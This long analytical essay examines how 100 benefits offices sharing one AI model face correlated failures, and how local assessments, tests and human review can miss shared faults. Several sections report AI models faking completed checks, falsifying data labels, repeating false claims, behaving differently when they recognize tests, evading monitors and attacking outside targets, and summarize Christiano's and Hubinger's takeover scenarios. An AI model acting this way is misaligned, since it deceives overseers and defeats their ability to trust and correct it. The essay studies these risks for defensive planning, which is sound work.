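A bank that holds many kinds of assets can survive a fall in any one of them. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, used simple models to show that diversifying this way can make the whole system more fragile. If many banks spread their risks in the same way, each is less likely to fail, but several are more likely to fail together.

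Take two banks and two assets, again with invented numbers. In a given year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses 15% or more.

If each bank holds a different asset, either kind of loss ruins it, so its chance of failure is 12%. Both banks fail in 1.4% of years (0.12 × 0.12). If each bank instead holds half of each asset, it can survive one moderate loss, which costs it only 10%. It fails if either asset has a severe loss or both have moderate ones, which happens in about 5% of years. But both banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together. Splitting the assets cuts each bank's own risk by more than half but raises the chance that both fail from 1.4% to about 5%.

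Each bank would choose to diversify. With these numbers, though, separate holdings are better for society only if the failure of both banks does more than six times as much harm as the failure of one. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from each other.

*Understanding the consequences of diversification on financial stability* (Banwo, Harrald and Medda, 2018) later found the same pattern in a simulation that also includes the wider economy. In the simulation, diversification made isolated bank failures rarer but joint failures more common, and led to more economic downturns. Both papers use models rather than records of real banks, so they show how the problem can arise but don't measure how often it does.

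A county that picks the most reliable model on the market is in much the same position as the bank. It lowers its own risk, but if the other 99 counties pick the same model for the same reason, they may raise the chance that all 100 fail together.

### The case for one good model

Without sharing, there would probably be a few good models and many worse ones, not the 100 equally good models that many of the arguments against sharing assume. A small rural office may have nobody who can evaluate a language model, so it might pick badly if it had to use a different one from its neighbors. A worse model would wrongly reject more people every month, a certain harm accepted to guard against a joint failure that might never happen.

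Sharing a model also makes its faults easier to find through testing. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000. A county that checks 2,300 old claims has about a 21% chance of including an affected one. If 100 counties share the model and pool their checks, they examine 230,000 claims and are almost certain to include some affected ones. If each county used a different model with its own equally rare fault, the same total number of checks would miss most of the faults.

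The same is true once the model is in use. A document that turns up once in 100,000 claims reaches an office with 400 claims a day about once in 250 working days. Among 100 such offices, it turns up every two or three days. The provider can then repair the model once for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when the outcomes come directly from one algorithm's ranking than when they come from many algorithms interacting.

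Equal treatment is another argument for sharing a model. Two families with the same income and documents should get the same answer regardless of which county they live in, and separate models would give them different answers more often.

These benefits are substantial, but having more users helps only with faults that somebody notices. A family that the model wrongly rejects may give up, and 100 offices can overlook an unreported error as easily as one. Also, if all 100 counties use the same model, nobody finds out whether another would have served families better.

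Hedden and Raghavan consider a version of this the most compelling objection to monoculture. They imagine people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, each person picking whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, a group that shares all its information may abandon it for good. Several separate groups are less likely to make the same mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that such groups identify the better option more often over a long enough period. They add that the problem shrinks if the shared system deliberately tries other options, or if some people ignore its advice. For example, a state could have a few counties try a second model.

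### Sharing or not, for 100 offices

Suppose the 100 offices can either share one good model or use separate, less reliable ones. The shared model has a 0.5% chance each month of a fault that makes every office fail. The separate models each have a 1% chance of failure and fail independently. Local causes, such as a clerk's mistake, are the same either way, so the comparison can ignore them. If K is the number of offices that fail in a month, then:

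| | One shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, E[K] | 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 | 100 × 1% = 1 |
| Expected square, E[K²] | 0.5% × 100² = 50 | 0.99 + 1² ≈ 2 |

The last entry is the variance plus the square of the average. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, sharing a model halves it. If harm grows with the square, so that ten failures at once are 100 times as bad as one, sharing is about 25 times worse.

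Few officials could say whether harm grows with the square of the number of offices that fail at once, but they could more easily compare the failure of all 100 offices with the failure of one. Separate models cause about one office failure a month, almost always when few other offices are failing. The shared model brings down all 100 offices once in 200 months. Sharing therefore does less harm if the failure of all 100 is less than about 200 times as bad as the failure of one.

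For overpaid benefits that the state can easily afford to repay, all 100 offices failing together is exactly 100 times as bad as one failing alone, so sharing a model is the better choice. In the recovery example, sharing is worse. If the state can help only five offices at once, households lose 288,000 household-weeks of benefits when all 100 offices fail, which is 480 times the 600 lost when one office fails alone. Sharing would be better only if the state could help at least 75 offices at once, or if the shared model's chance of failure fell from 0.5% to about 0.2% a month.

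The calculation favors the separate models because it assumes that they share no faults. If a tenth of their risk instead comes from faults that hit all of them together, the expected square rises from 2 to about 12, and sharing a model is only about four times worse. If half of their risk is shared, all 100 offices fail together as often as they would with the shared model, and they also have separate failures. The state would then be better off sharing a model even if harm grew with the square.

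There aren't 100 good models to choose from, either. If the state divided its counties among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the expected square of the number of failed counties would be 34. That is still lower than the shared model's 50, but the expected number of failures would be twice as high. Dividing the counties would be worthwhile only if the state could cope much better with 33 failed counties than with 100.

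Whether offices should share a model depends on how much more reliable the shared model is, how many offices the state can help at once, and how often the alternatives would fail together anyway. A county that tests its own model learns only part of the first and nothing about the other two.

### One system built from several models

Besides sharing one model or each using a different one, organizations could share a system that combines the models they would have used separately. Hedden and Raghavan argue that such a system can match or beat the separate models, because at worst it could copy their decisions and at best it uses all of their information in every decision.

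Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulated job market with 1,000 candidates. Each estimate of a candidate's quality was the true value plus a random error. Firms either shared one estimate, made separate estimates, or shared the average of all the separate ones. Firms that shared the average hired the best people, firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. However, the simulation assumed that the errors were independent, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible for real people or algorithms.

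For the benefits offices, the state could run every claim through three models and take the majority answer. Suppose each model again has an independent 1% chance of a fault in a given month. If each model serves a third of the counties, some counties fail in about 3% of months. With majority voting, no county fails unless at least two models are faulty, which happens in about 0.03% of months. All 100 counties then fail together, but so rarely that the expected number of failures per month falls from 1 to 0.03, and the expected square of that number falls from 34 to 3. The combined system therefore does less expected harm whether harm is proportional to the number of failures or to its square.

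This is a strong argument, and it shows that using one system everywhere need not mean depending on one model. But every county still shares the software that combines the answers. If that software has more than about a 0.3% chance of failing each month, the advantage disappears when harm grows with the square. The models' faults may also coincide. If a fault in one model has a 10% chance of also being in any given other, the expected square is at most 30 with voting and 40 with divided counties, so the gap is much smaller. In tests on programming problems and legal questions, voting helped less than independence would predict, and sometimes did worse than the best single model.

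Combining may also be impractical. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building a system from many hiring managers' judgments would mean asking every manager, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Running three language models on each claim is easier, but it costs more than running one.

A state that trained its own models could try to get varied models from a single dataset. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied when several models trained on the same examples will rarely all be wrong about the same case. Training several models this way works if the errors come from chance in training, because each run is another opportunity to get the case right, but not if they come from something missing from the examples.

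If one pay stub in 1,000 comes from the troublesome payroll company, a training set of 1,000 random pay stubs has a 37% chance of containing none from that company. Every model trained on a set without them may misread that company's stubs, however many models the state trains. With 5,000 pay stubs, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the counties pooled their old claims, they could build a much larger set than any one of them has.

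## What local assessments can show about a misaligned model

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Adding pay stubs to the training data can teach a model to read them, but this helps less if the model can already read them and the problem is misalignment.

Suppose the benefits offices' system must look up every applicant's earnings in a state wage database before it labels a claim. In training, the model got high scores for finishing tasks, and it learned to make tasks look finished. This does no harm while the database works, because the easiest way to make a wage check look finished is to do it. When the database is down, the model reports checks it never made.

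The example is invented, but OpenAI has tested for something similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models a task requiring a search tool but made the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

An ordinary shared error, such as the misread pay stub, occurs whenever the model is given a document that triggers it. A misaligned model, however, might handle the same document well in a test and badly in actual use.

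### From one hidden fault to 100 approvals

The argument that local assessments can miss a misaligned model has four steps:

1. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. They therefore have the same dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain conditions.
2. A disposition may appear only under some conditions, such as a database outage.
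3. An organization's own tests may not create those conditions.
4. Many organizations can therefore approve a model with the same hidden fault, and their approvals are not separate evidence that it is safe.

Developers assume that copies of a model share dispositions. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and inferred that Fable 5 would misbehave about as often, because the underlying model is the same. The inference is sensible, but by the same reasoning Fable 5 would also share any fault the tests missed.

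An experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, shows how much a model's misbehavior can depend on the prompt. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo then ran 20,000 more with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, but none did. A tester who used only the prompts explaining the harm would have concluded that Astra doesn't falsify labels. Even with the original prompts, a tester who stopped after 200 runs would have had a 71% chance of seeing no false labels.

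A county could easily miss the wage-check fault if it tests the system on old claims with saved copies of the wage records, because the saved records are always available. Automating the assessment could make this worse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that AI may take over the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it. If a county asked the same model to design its tests, the model designing them would have whatever fault the county was looking for.

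The number of approvals matters little when counties use much the same test. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden fault, and each county's test has a 5% chance of exposing it. If the tests are independent, all 100 would miss a real fault only 0.6% of the time, so 100 clean results cut the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.01%. But if every county uses much the same test, either all of them expose the fault or none do. One hundred clean results then cut the probability only to 1.9%, the same as a single clean result would. Pooled records of safe operation have the same problem.

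Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that the benefit of protecting an AI system with several layers of safety techniques depends on how correlated the layers' failures are.

A hidden fault in 100 offices can appear at different times or all at once, depending on what triggers it. If each county's connection to the wage database fails on a different day, the false wage checks will be scattered over the year, but if the state's database goes down, all 100 systems may start reporting false checks the same morning.

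### Christiano's and Hubinger's arguments

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a much larger version of this problem. Training searches through many possible patterns of behavior and keeps those that score well. Some of these patterns might seek influence, and they would score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved then rewards the appearance of good behavior. A careless test could make the problem worse by teaching the systems what to imitate.

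At first, such systems would be useful and look harmless. Eventually society might depend on them so heavily that it couldn't recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. The systems could then gain more by controlling what was left after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A local shock would cause a few systems to fail, and their failures would make the shock worse, pushing more systems into unfamiliar conditions where they would fail too.

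This scenario combines a common cause with a cascade. Similar training could give different models the same tendency, though identical weights would make a shared tendency more likely. The essay is an argument about possible future systems and contains no measurements. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking patterns, and he writes in the comments that the median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

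In a reply to Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He said every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but this is unlikely. Wei Dai answered that joint failures don't always need close coordination, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. Ngo still thought the outcome depended on whether enough systems would cooperate despite opposition from the others. Mutual policing would be less reassuring among copies of one model, because the copy doing the checking could have the same fault, as in the earlier example of the state's checking tool.

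AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a 2020 essay that advanced AI systems would probably be alike in how well aligned they were. Training a leading model costs far more than running one, so most organizations would use or adapt an existing model. Those that trained their own would imitate what had already worked, because failure would be expensive. Developers would also use existing models to help build new ones, which would tend to pass on the existing models' alignment or misalignment. Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned systems were unlikely to exist side by side. If all of them were deceptive, they could wait for a good moment and act together, and people would have seen no smaller failure beforehand.

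One commenter agreed that the algorithms would be similar but expected companies to fine-tune their models on different data, which could change how aligned each one was. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a general model can do every task an organization needs. After that, further training mostly specifies which task to do, and doesn't change whether the model is really trying to do it.

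Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice partly supports the commenter, because further training changed how a small model behaved. But many organizations, including the benefits offices in the example, only add instructions and data to a model they rent. Hubinger was largely right that organizations rely on a few providers' models, though several companies still train their own, which can differ in alignment.

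The same commenter suggested several ways an early warning could come. A misaligned system might be too incompetent to hide its behavior, might act early because a new model was about to replace it, or might reveal its misalignment in a laboratory. Hubinger accepted that similarity between systems wouldn't make a laboratory less likely to discover the misalignment. But a misaligned system would have less reason to act early if its replacement was likely to have similar goals.

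METR (an independent evaluator) and Redwood Research investigated the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and found that agents in separate test environments had communicated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The incident therefore shows behavior spreading between agents as well as the effects of a shared cause.

### Models that recognize tests

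A test can fail to create the right conditions because the model recognizes it as a test. Researchers look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the text a model produces while it reasons. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples contained signs that the model recognized an evaluation, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

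Signs that a model recognized it was being tested were less common in more realistic tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra continue each one in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. OpenAI suggests that researchers can treat an evaluation in which a model reasons about its grading or monitoring much like an evaluation whose questions the model saw in training.

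Newer models show more signs of recognizing tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict, but still rates the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low.

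Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. The clearest evidence that it can comes from a 2025 model, described in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test simply makes ethical principles more salient to the model. That would be better than deliberate deception, but a customer who relied on the test results would still overestimate how well the model behaves.

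A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute doesn't yet know how much Astra's suspicions affected its actions.

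A model that recognizes when it is being tested could make a customer's test understate its misbehavior. Suppose a model deliberately mishandles 1% of claims but behaves perfectly whenever its reasoning mentions a test, which happens in half of the test runs. The measured rate will be 0.5%. A tester who can read the reasoning could exclude those runs and recover the true rate of 1%. OpenAI made a similar check on its simulated coding tasks. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test.

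This correction works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests that recognizing a test can influence a model's behavior without appearing in its reasoning. If a model recognized every test without saying so and behaved well each time, the tester would find no misbehavior, even with 200,000 claims instead of 200.

A county may not be able to read any of the model's reasoning. Even Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. A county's test may also contain obvious clues that it is a test, such as invented names or a database that always returns the same record. If 100 counties use the same vendor's test kit, their tests will all contain the same clues.

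But sorting claims gives a model relatively few clues about whether it is being tested. An old claim used as a test looks much like a new one if it arrives through the usual software, whereas a laboratory's staged opportunity for sabotage may look suspicious. A county's test is therefore probably decent evidence about routine sorting, but much weaker evidence about situations the county has to stage, especially if the system can also change records or send messages.

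### Different contexts, many users and repairs

Copies of a model can behave very differently depending on the context. In the institute's cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't say whether internet access was allowed. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

This weakens the inference from shared weights to shared behavior. A county that gives its copy clear instructions might avoid a fault that appears in a neighboring county, and its local assessment can show whether those instructions work in ordinary cases. This doesn't refute the premise that the copies share a disposition, because the neighbor's copy would probably also behave better with the same instructions. Context also offers less protection when counties use the same vendor's instructions or when an event such as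 the wage-database outage affects them all.

Instructions also help some models more than others. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A safeguard that a county tested on one model may make much less difference on the next.

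As with rare documents, a fault in a widely used model is more likely to be noticed early. This is an objection to the claim that 100 organizations can keep approving the same hidden fault. If each of the 100 counties loses its connection to the wage database on one random day a year, someone has a chance to discover the false checks about twice a week.

Somebody still has to compare the reported checks with the database's log. Asking the model may not be enough, because Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Christiano raises a different problem, that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a stronger response.

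So far, developers have learned something from smaller failures. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which could reveal a pattern that no single county would see. The monitoring has limits, because Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found no actions by Astra that were part of a broader misaligned plan.

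Once somebody finds a fault, the developer can correct every copy. This objection weakens the unstated assumption that the fault will last long enough to do great harm. It doesn't weaken the premise that the copies share dispositions, because it depends on the copies being the same, and it doesn't make local tests any better at finding a hidden fault.

Corrections can reduce serious misbehavior. On the 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehavior and Astra received 34. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. A new version can improve one disposition and worsen another, and both changes reach every customer who switches to it.

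Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that corrections might eventually become impossible. If AI systems did most of the world's work, people would have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Claims sorting is far from that point. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, and a county could do without its system for a while if it still employed enough people who could sort claims by hand.

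## How an assessment can include shared failure

County A's original assessment names the product and puts the chance of a serious failure at 1% a month. It estimates that a failure would leave 300 households without food money for two weeks. The backup is six caseworkers from the neighboring county, who cleared a test backlog within days. A caseworker also reviews every claim the system sorts.

The severity and backup lines hold only if the neighbor's system is working. A revised version might look like this:

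| Original line | Revised line | Who has the information | Can County A get it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Also the model, its version, its host, and whether the software requests a snapshot or an alias | The vendor | Usually |
| "Vendor's standard setup" | The template and connecting software, with version numbers | The vendor | In part |
| Nothing | All 100 offices use this model, including the neighbor that lends caseworkers | Vendors, the provider and the other offices | Only for offices it asks |
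| 600 household-weeks without benefits | 3,000 if the neighbor fails too, and about 288,000 statewide if all 100 offices fail in the same week | The state and the other offices | No |
| Six borrowed caseworkers, tested | No borrowed caseworkers, tested with the county's own staff | The county, its neighbors and any backup vendor | Only its own part |

### What one office can find out

An email to the vendor may be enough to fill in the top two lines. If the vendor won't hand over its template, the office can still ask how many other customers use it.

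Larger organizations often lack this information too. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator, surveyed 196 financial firms in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For supplier systems, most relied on the suppliers' assurances and contracts. Firms are now negotiating for audit rights and terms on model updates. Counties have little bargaining power individually, but could ask for the same terms if 100 of them bought together.

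Finding out who else depends on the model is harder. A vendor knows its own customers, but other vendors may use the same model. Surveys give a rough idea. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's. A firm could infer that many competitors share its provider, but not that they run the same version.

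County A can call its neighbor and ask whether it uses the same model. County A's recovery plan depends on that one county, so the neighbor's answer matters more than whether 60 or 90 other offices use the model. The state could find out how many offices use it by sending each one a short form.

The office also has to test its backup differently. It could switch the system off for two days and see how many claims its own staff can sort, instead of borrowing six caseworkers. If 400 claims arrive each day and the staff sort 80, an outage of ten working days would leave a backlog of 3,200. A backup vendor should have to tell the office how much capacity it has promised to other customers. Only a minority of firms in the UK survey had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

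### Setting a rough correlation figure

An office can start with a checklist. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share, with a way to test for each:

- training data
- the underlying model, or a common ancestor
- training methods and vendor
- instructions, tools and connecting software
- the method of checking answers, such as another language model or a fixed rule
- the standard that the check applies, such as a written specification or the need it was meant to serve

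Changing vendors addresses the third item and only part of the second. Ghanem developed the list for software security and included no numbers, so an office has to supply its own.

One way to estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause, is to split County A's 1% by cause. Suppose its experts attribute 0.5% to a clerk loading the wrong income limits, 0.2% to somebody switching off the second reader, 0.2% to the model misreading pay stubs, and 0.1% to a missing rule in the vendor's template. Other offices share the last two causes, so β is 0.3. Another expert might put those two causes at 0.1% in total, for a β of 0.1. Both estimates may be too high, because a shared fault might not cause a serious failure in every office.

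Testing gives better evidence when a state is choosing between models. Suppose it runs two candidates on the same 2,000 old claims, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about five claims. If both are in fact wrong on 34, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (0.017 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31.

With only 34 joint errors, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.45. The state should test each model with the instructions and software it will actually use, because these can also cause shared errors. The result describes errors on individual claims, so the assessment can't use it directly as the correlation between monthly failures. But if another pair of equally accurate models shares only ten errors, that pair is probably the better choice for a second opinion.

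To test a system that checks another, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the other system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the earlier example, the state's tool missed 80% of the bad batches from the office's model but only 20% of those in ordinary tests, a ratio of 4. Ghanem recommends measuring each type of error separately and repeating the test whenever either model changes.

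Often the office doesn't need a precise figure. Suppose County A will accept an average of 10 household-weeks without benefits per month from serious failures. It could keep its current plan, or it could train a reserve of its own staff to sort claims by hand. The reserve would shorten recovery from ten weeks to four when the neighbor can't help. With the chance of failure still at 1% a month, the expected harm is:

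| β | Current plan | With a trained reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.5 household-weeks a month | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 27.6 | 11.4 |

The current plan is acceptable if β is below about 0.16, and the reserve raises that limit to about 0.66. The experts' range for β, 0.1 to 0.3, includes the first limit but is well below the second, so they can agree on the reserve without settling their disagreement about β. If they thought β might be as high as 0.9, the reserve wouldn't be enough.

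### Comparing and testing across organizations

Even a careful office would miss some shared failures. The Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed this problem in June 2026. According to minutes the Bank published in August, one of the Consortium's working groups distinguished fast disruption from slow disruption. A provider's outage can affect many firms within minutes, while correlated errors may build up gradually and become apparent only when somebody compares firms.

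Suppose each county confirms about four wrong rejections a month for ordinary reasons, and a fault in the shared model adds one more. County A sees five instead of four, well within the usual variation of about two either way. Across 100 counties, the total rises from 400 to 500, while the usual variation is only about 20 if the ordinary errors are independent. The state would notice the increase at once if the counties reported their errors and somebody added them up. If the counties also record the type of document, the state may be able to trace the increase to one company's pay stubs.

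Consortium members thought that effective testing might also need to involve several firms at once. They proposed that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behavior of AI systems, as well as whether each firm can deploy its own safely. They cautioned against forecasting specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, which uses simulation exercises to explore how things could go wrong. Another working group suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs, and members also discussed more standardized reports of AI incidents.

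A state could hold such an exercise in an afternoon. It might ask all 100 offices to imagine that their system has been wrongly rejecting families for a month, then ask each office whom it would call and how many people it would need. If 40 offices name the same staffing agency, the state has found a problem that no office's own test would reveal. The state can't use the exercise to estimate how likely the failure is, but every office can use it to improve the severity and backup lines of its assessment.

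These proposals are the members' views and not the policy of the Bank, the FCA or the members' employers. The co-chairs promised a final publication later in 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The Bank of England's official position is more general. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers, which supports the members' concern but does not endorse their remedies.

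### Is human review an independent check?

County A's assessment relies on a caseworker to catch the system's mistakes. A caseworker who has already seen the system's answer may not judge independently, and caseworkers in 100 counties may all see the same plausible mistake.

The most relevant experiment is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). In it, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles took a 45-question test on SNAP rules. Of the caseworkers, 31 worked unaided and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

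The chatbot's suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on easy questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right only about 30% of the time, compared with 75% for those who worked unaided. That comparison used only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Caseworkers also couldn't judge how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

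Gosciak and colleagues didn't measure whether the caseworkers' errors coincided, but their figures can illustrate how often they might. Suppose one caseworker in each of two counties reviews similar claims, and their errors are otherwise independent. If each is right 75% of the time, both are wrong in about 6% of cases. If the same wrong label reduces each one's accuracy to 30%, both are wrong in 49%.

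Adding reviewers makes this worse. A majority of three caseworkers would be right 84% of the time without the label but only 22% of the time with it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if a shared influence can push the whole group's accuracy below 50%, a majority vote keeps a minimum error rate however many people join. Otherwise, a large enough group still reaches the right answer.

The people in the experiment support clients across a dozen or more programs and had to answer without looking anything up, so county staff might do better. But expertise may not be enough to protect them from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to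 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were better at correcting a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (81% versus 85% with a human first reader) because the AI raised more false alarms.

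AI help can even make people's errors less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared groups' combined accuracy with what it would have been if their members' errors were independent. The shortfall was 5.1 percentage points without AI and 2.3 points with AI help during the task. This doesn't necessarily contradict the caseworker study, because good advice can remove mistakes that people would have shared on hard cases, while bad advice creates shared mistakes on other cases. To learn whether its staff will catch the model's errors, an office needs to check their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong rather than their average accuracy across all cases.

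A caseworker should record a judgment before seeing the system's label, because this order can protect the caseworker's independence. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed thousands of human forecasters and found that teammates who could see each other's forecasts were wrong together about 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. Receiving the same training didn't make forecasters more likely to be wrong together.

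Doing this for every claim would take most of the time the system saves, but the office could do it for a random 5%, or 20 of its 400 daily claims. It could also plant known errors and count how many the caseworkers catch when they can see the label. The office should report that catch rate in the assessment instead of only stating that a person reviews every claim. Two more remedies listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) are making reviewers explain why they agree with the system and auditing a sample of those agreements.

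Human review becomes less practical when AI systems act on their own. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic" (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). Sorting claims is still slow enough for a person to check each one.

### Objections to the longer assessment

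A small rural office may not have the staff for this work. But much of it is the same for every county, so the state can do it once. If the revised assessment takes 40 hours and 30 of those concern the shared model, 100 offices working separately would spend 4,000 hours. If the state did the shared part, the total would be 1,030 hours. Offices could also skip the revised assessment for minor uses, such as drafting a newsletter.

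Confidentiality is a harder problem. Vendors may refuse to disclose their customers or instructions, and a list of every office that uses a given library would be valuable to attackers. The state could keep the list and tell each office only whether its backup partners depend on the same model. There is a precedent for this, since EU financial firms already keep registers of their technology contracts for supervisors. Voluntary reporting would be weaker, because the offices with the most embarrassing failures have the most reason not to report them.

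A critic could also object that a β of 0.3 in a signed document looks like a measurement when it is a guess. The office can reduce this danger by recording the range, the people who chose it and the value at which the decision would change. The range could still miss the true value, for example if the experts relied on the same vendor's briefing and all set it too low.

The objection to shared tests is the most serious, because a shared test can create a new shared blind spot. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* has 459 SNAP scenarios with answers checked by policy experts. Gosciak and colleagues built a set of 770 questions, which they are making available to government agencies. If all 100 counties relied on one of these sets, they would all miss whatever it left out. Developers might also train their models on the questions. In *SNAP scenarios*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues say they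 have held back 270 questions for agencies worried about this.

A test's format can hide problems too. The benefits chatbot that inspired the experiment scored 85% on multiple-choice questions but 76% on open-ended questions of the same kind. Neither format would show whether a model can read a badly scanned pay stub.

Counties can keep the advantages of a common test by adding their own claims to it. Tests on 100 different sets of claims are much more likely to reveal a rare fault than 100 tests on the same set. The counties should keep these claims private and replace them regularly, as Ghanem recommends for such test sets. They also need to share what they find, since only a handful of counties may detect the fault.
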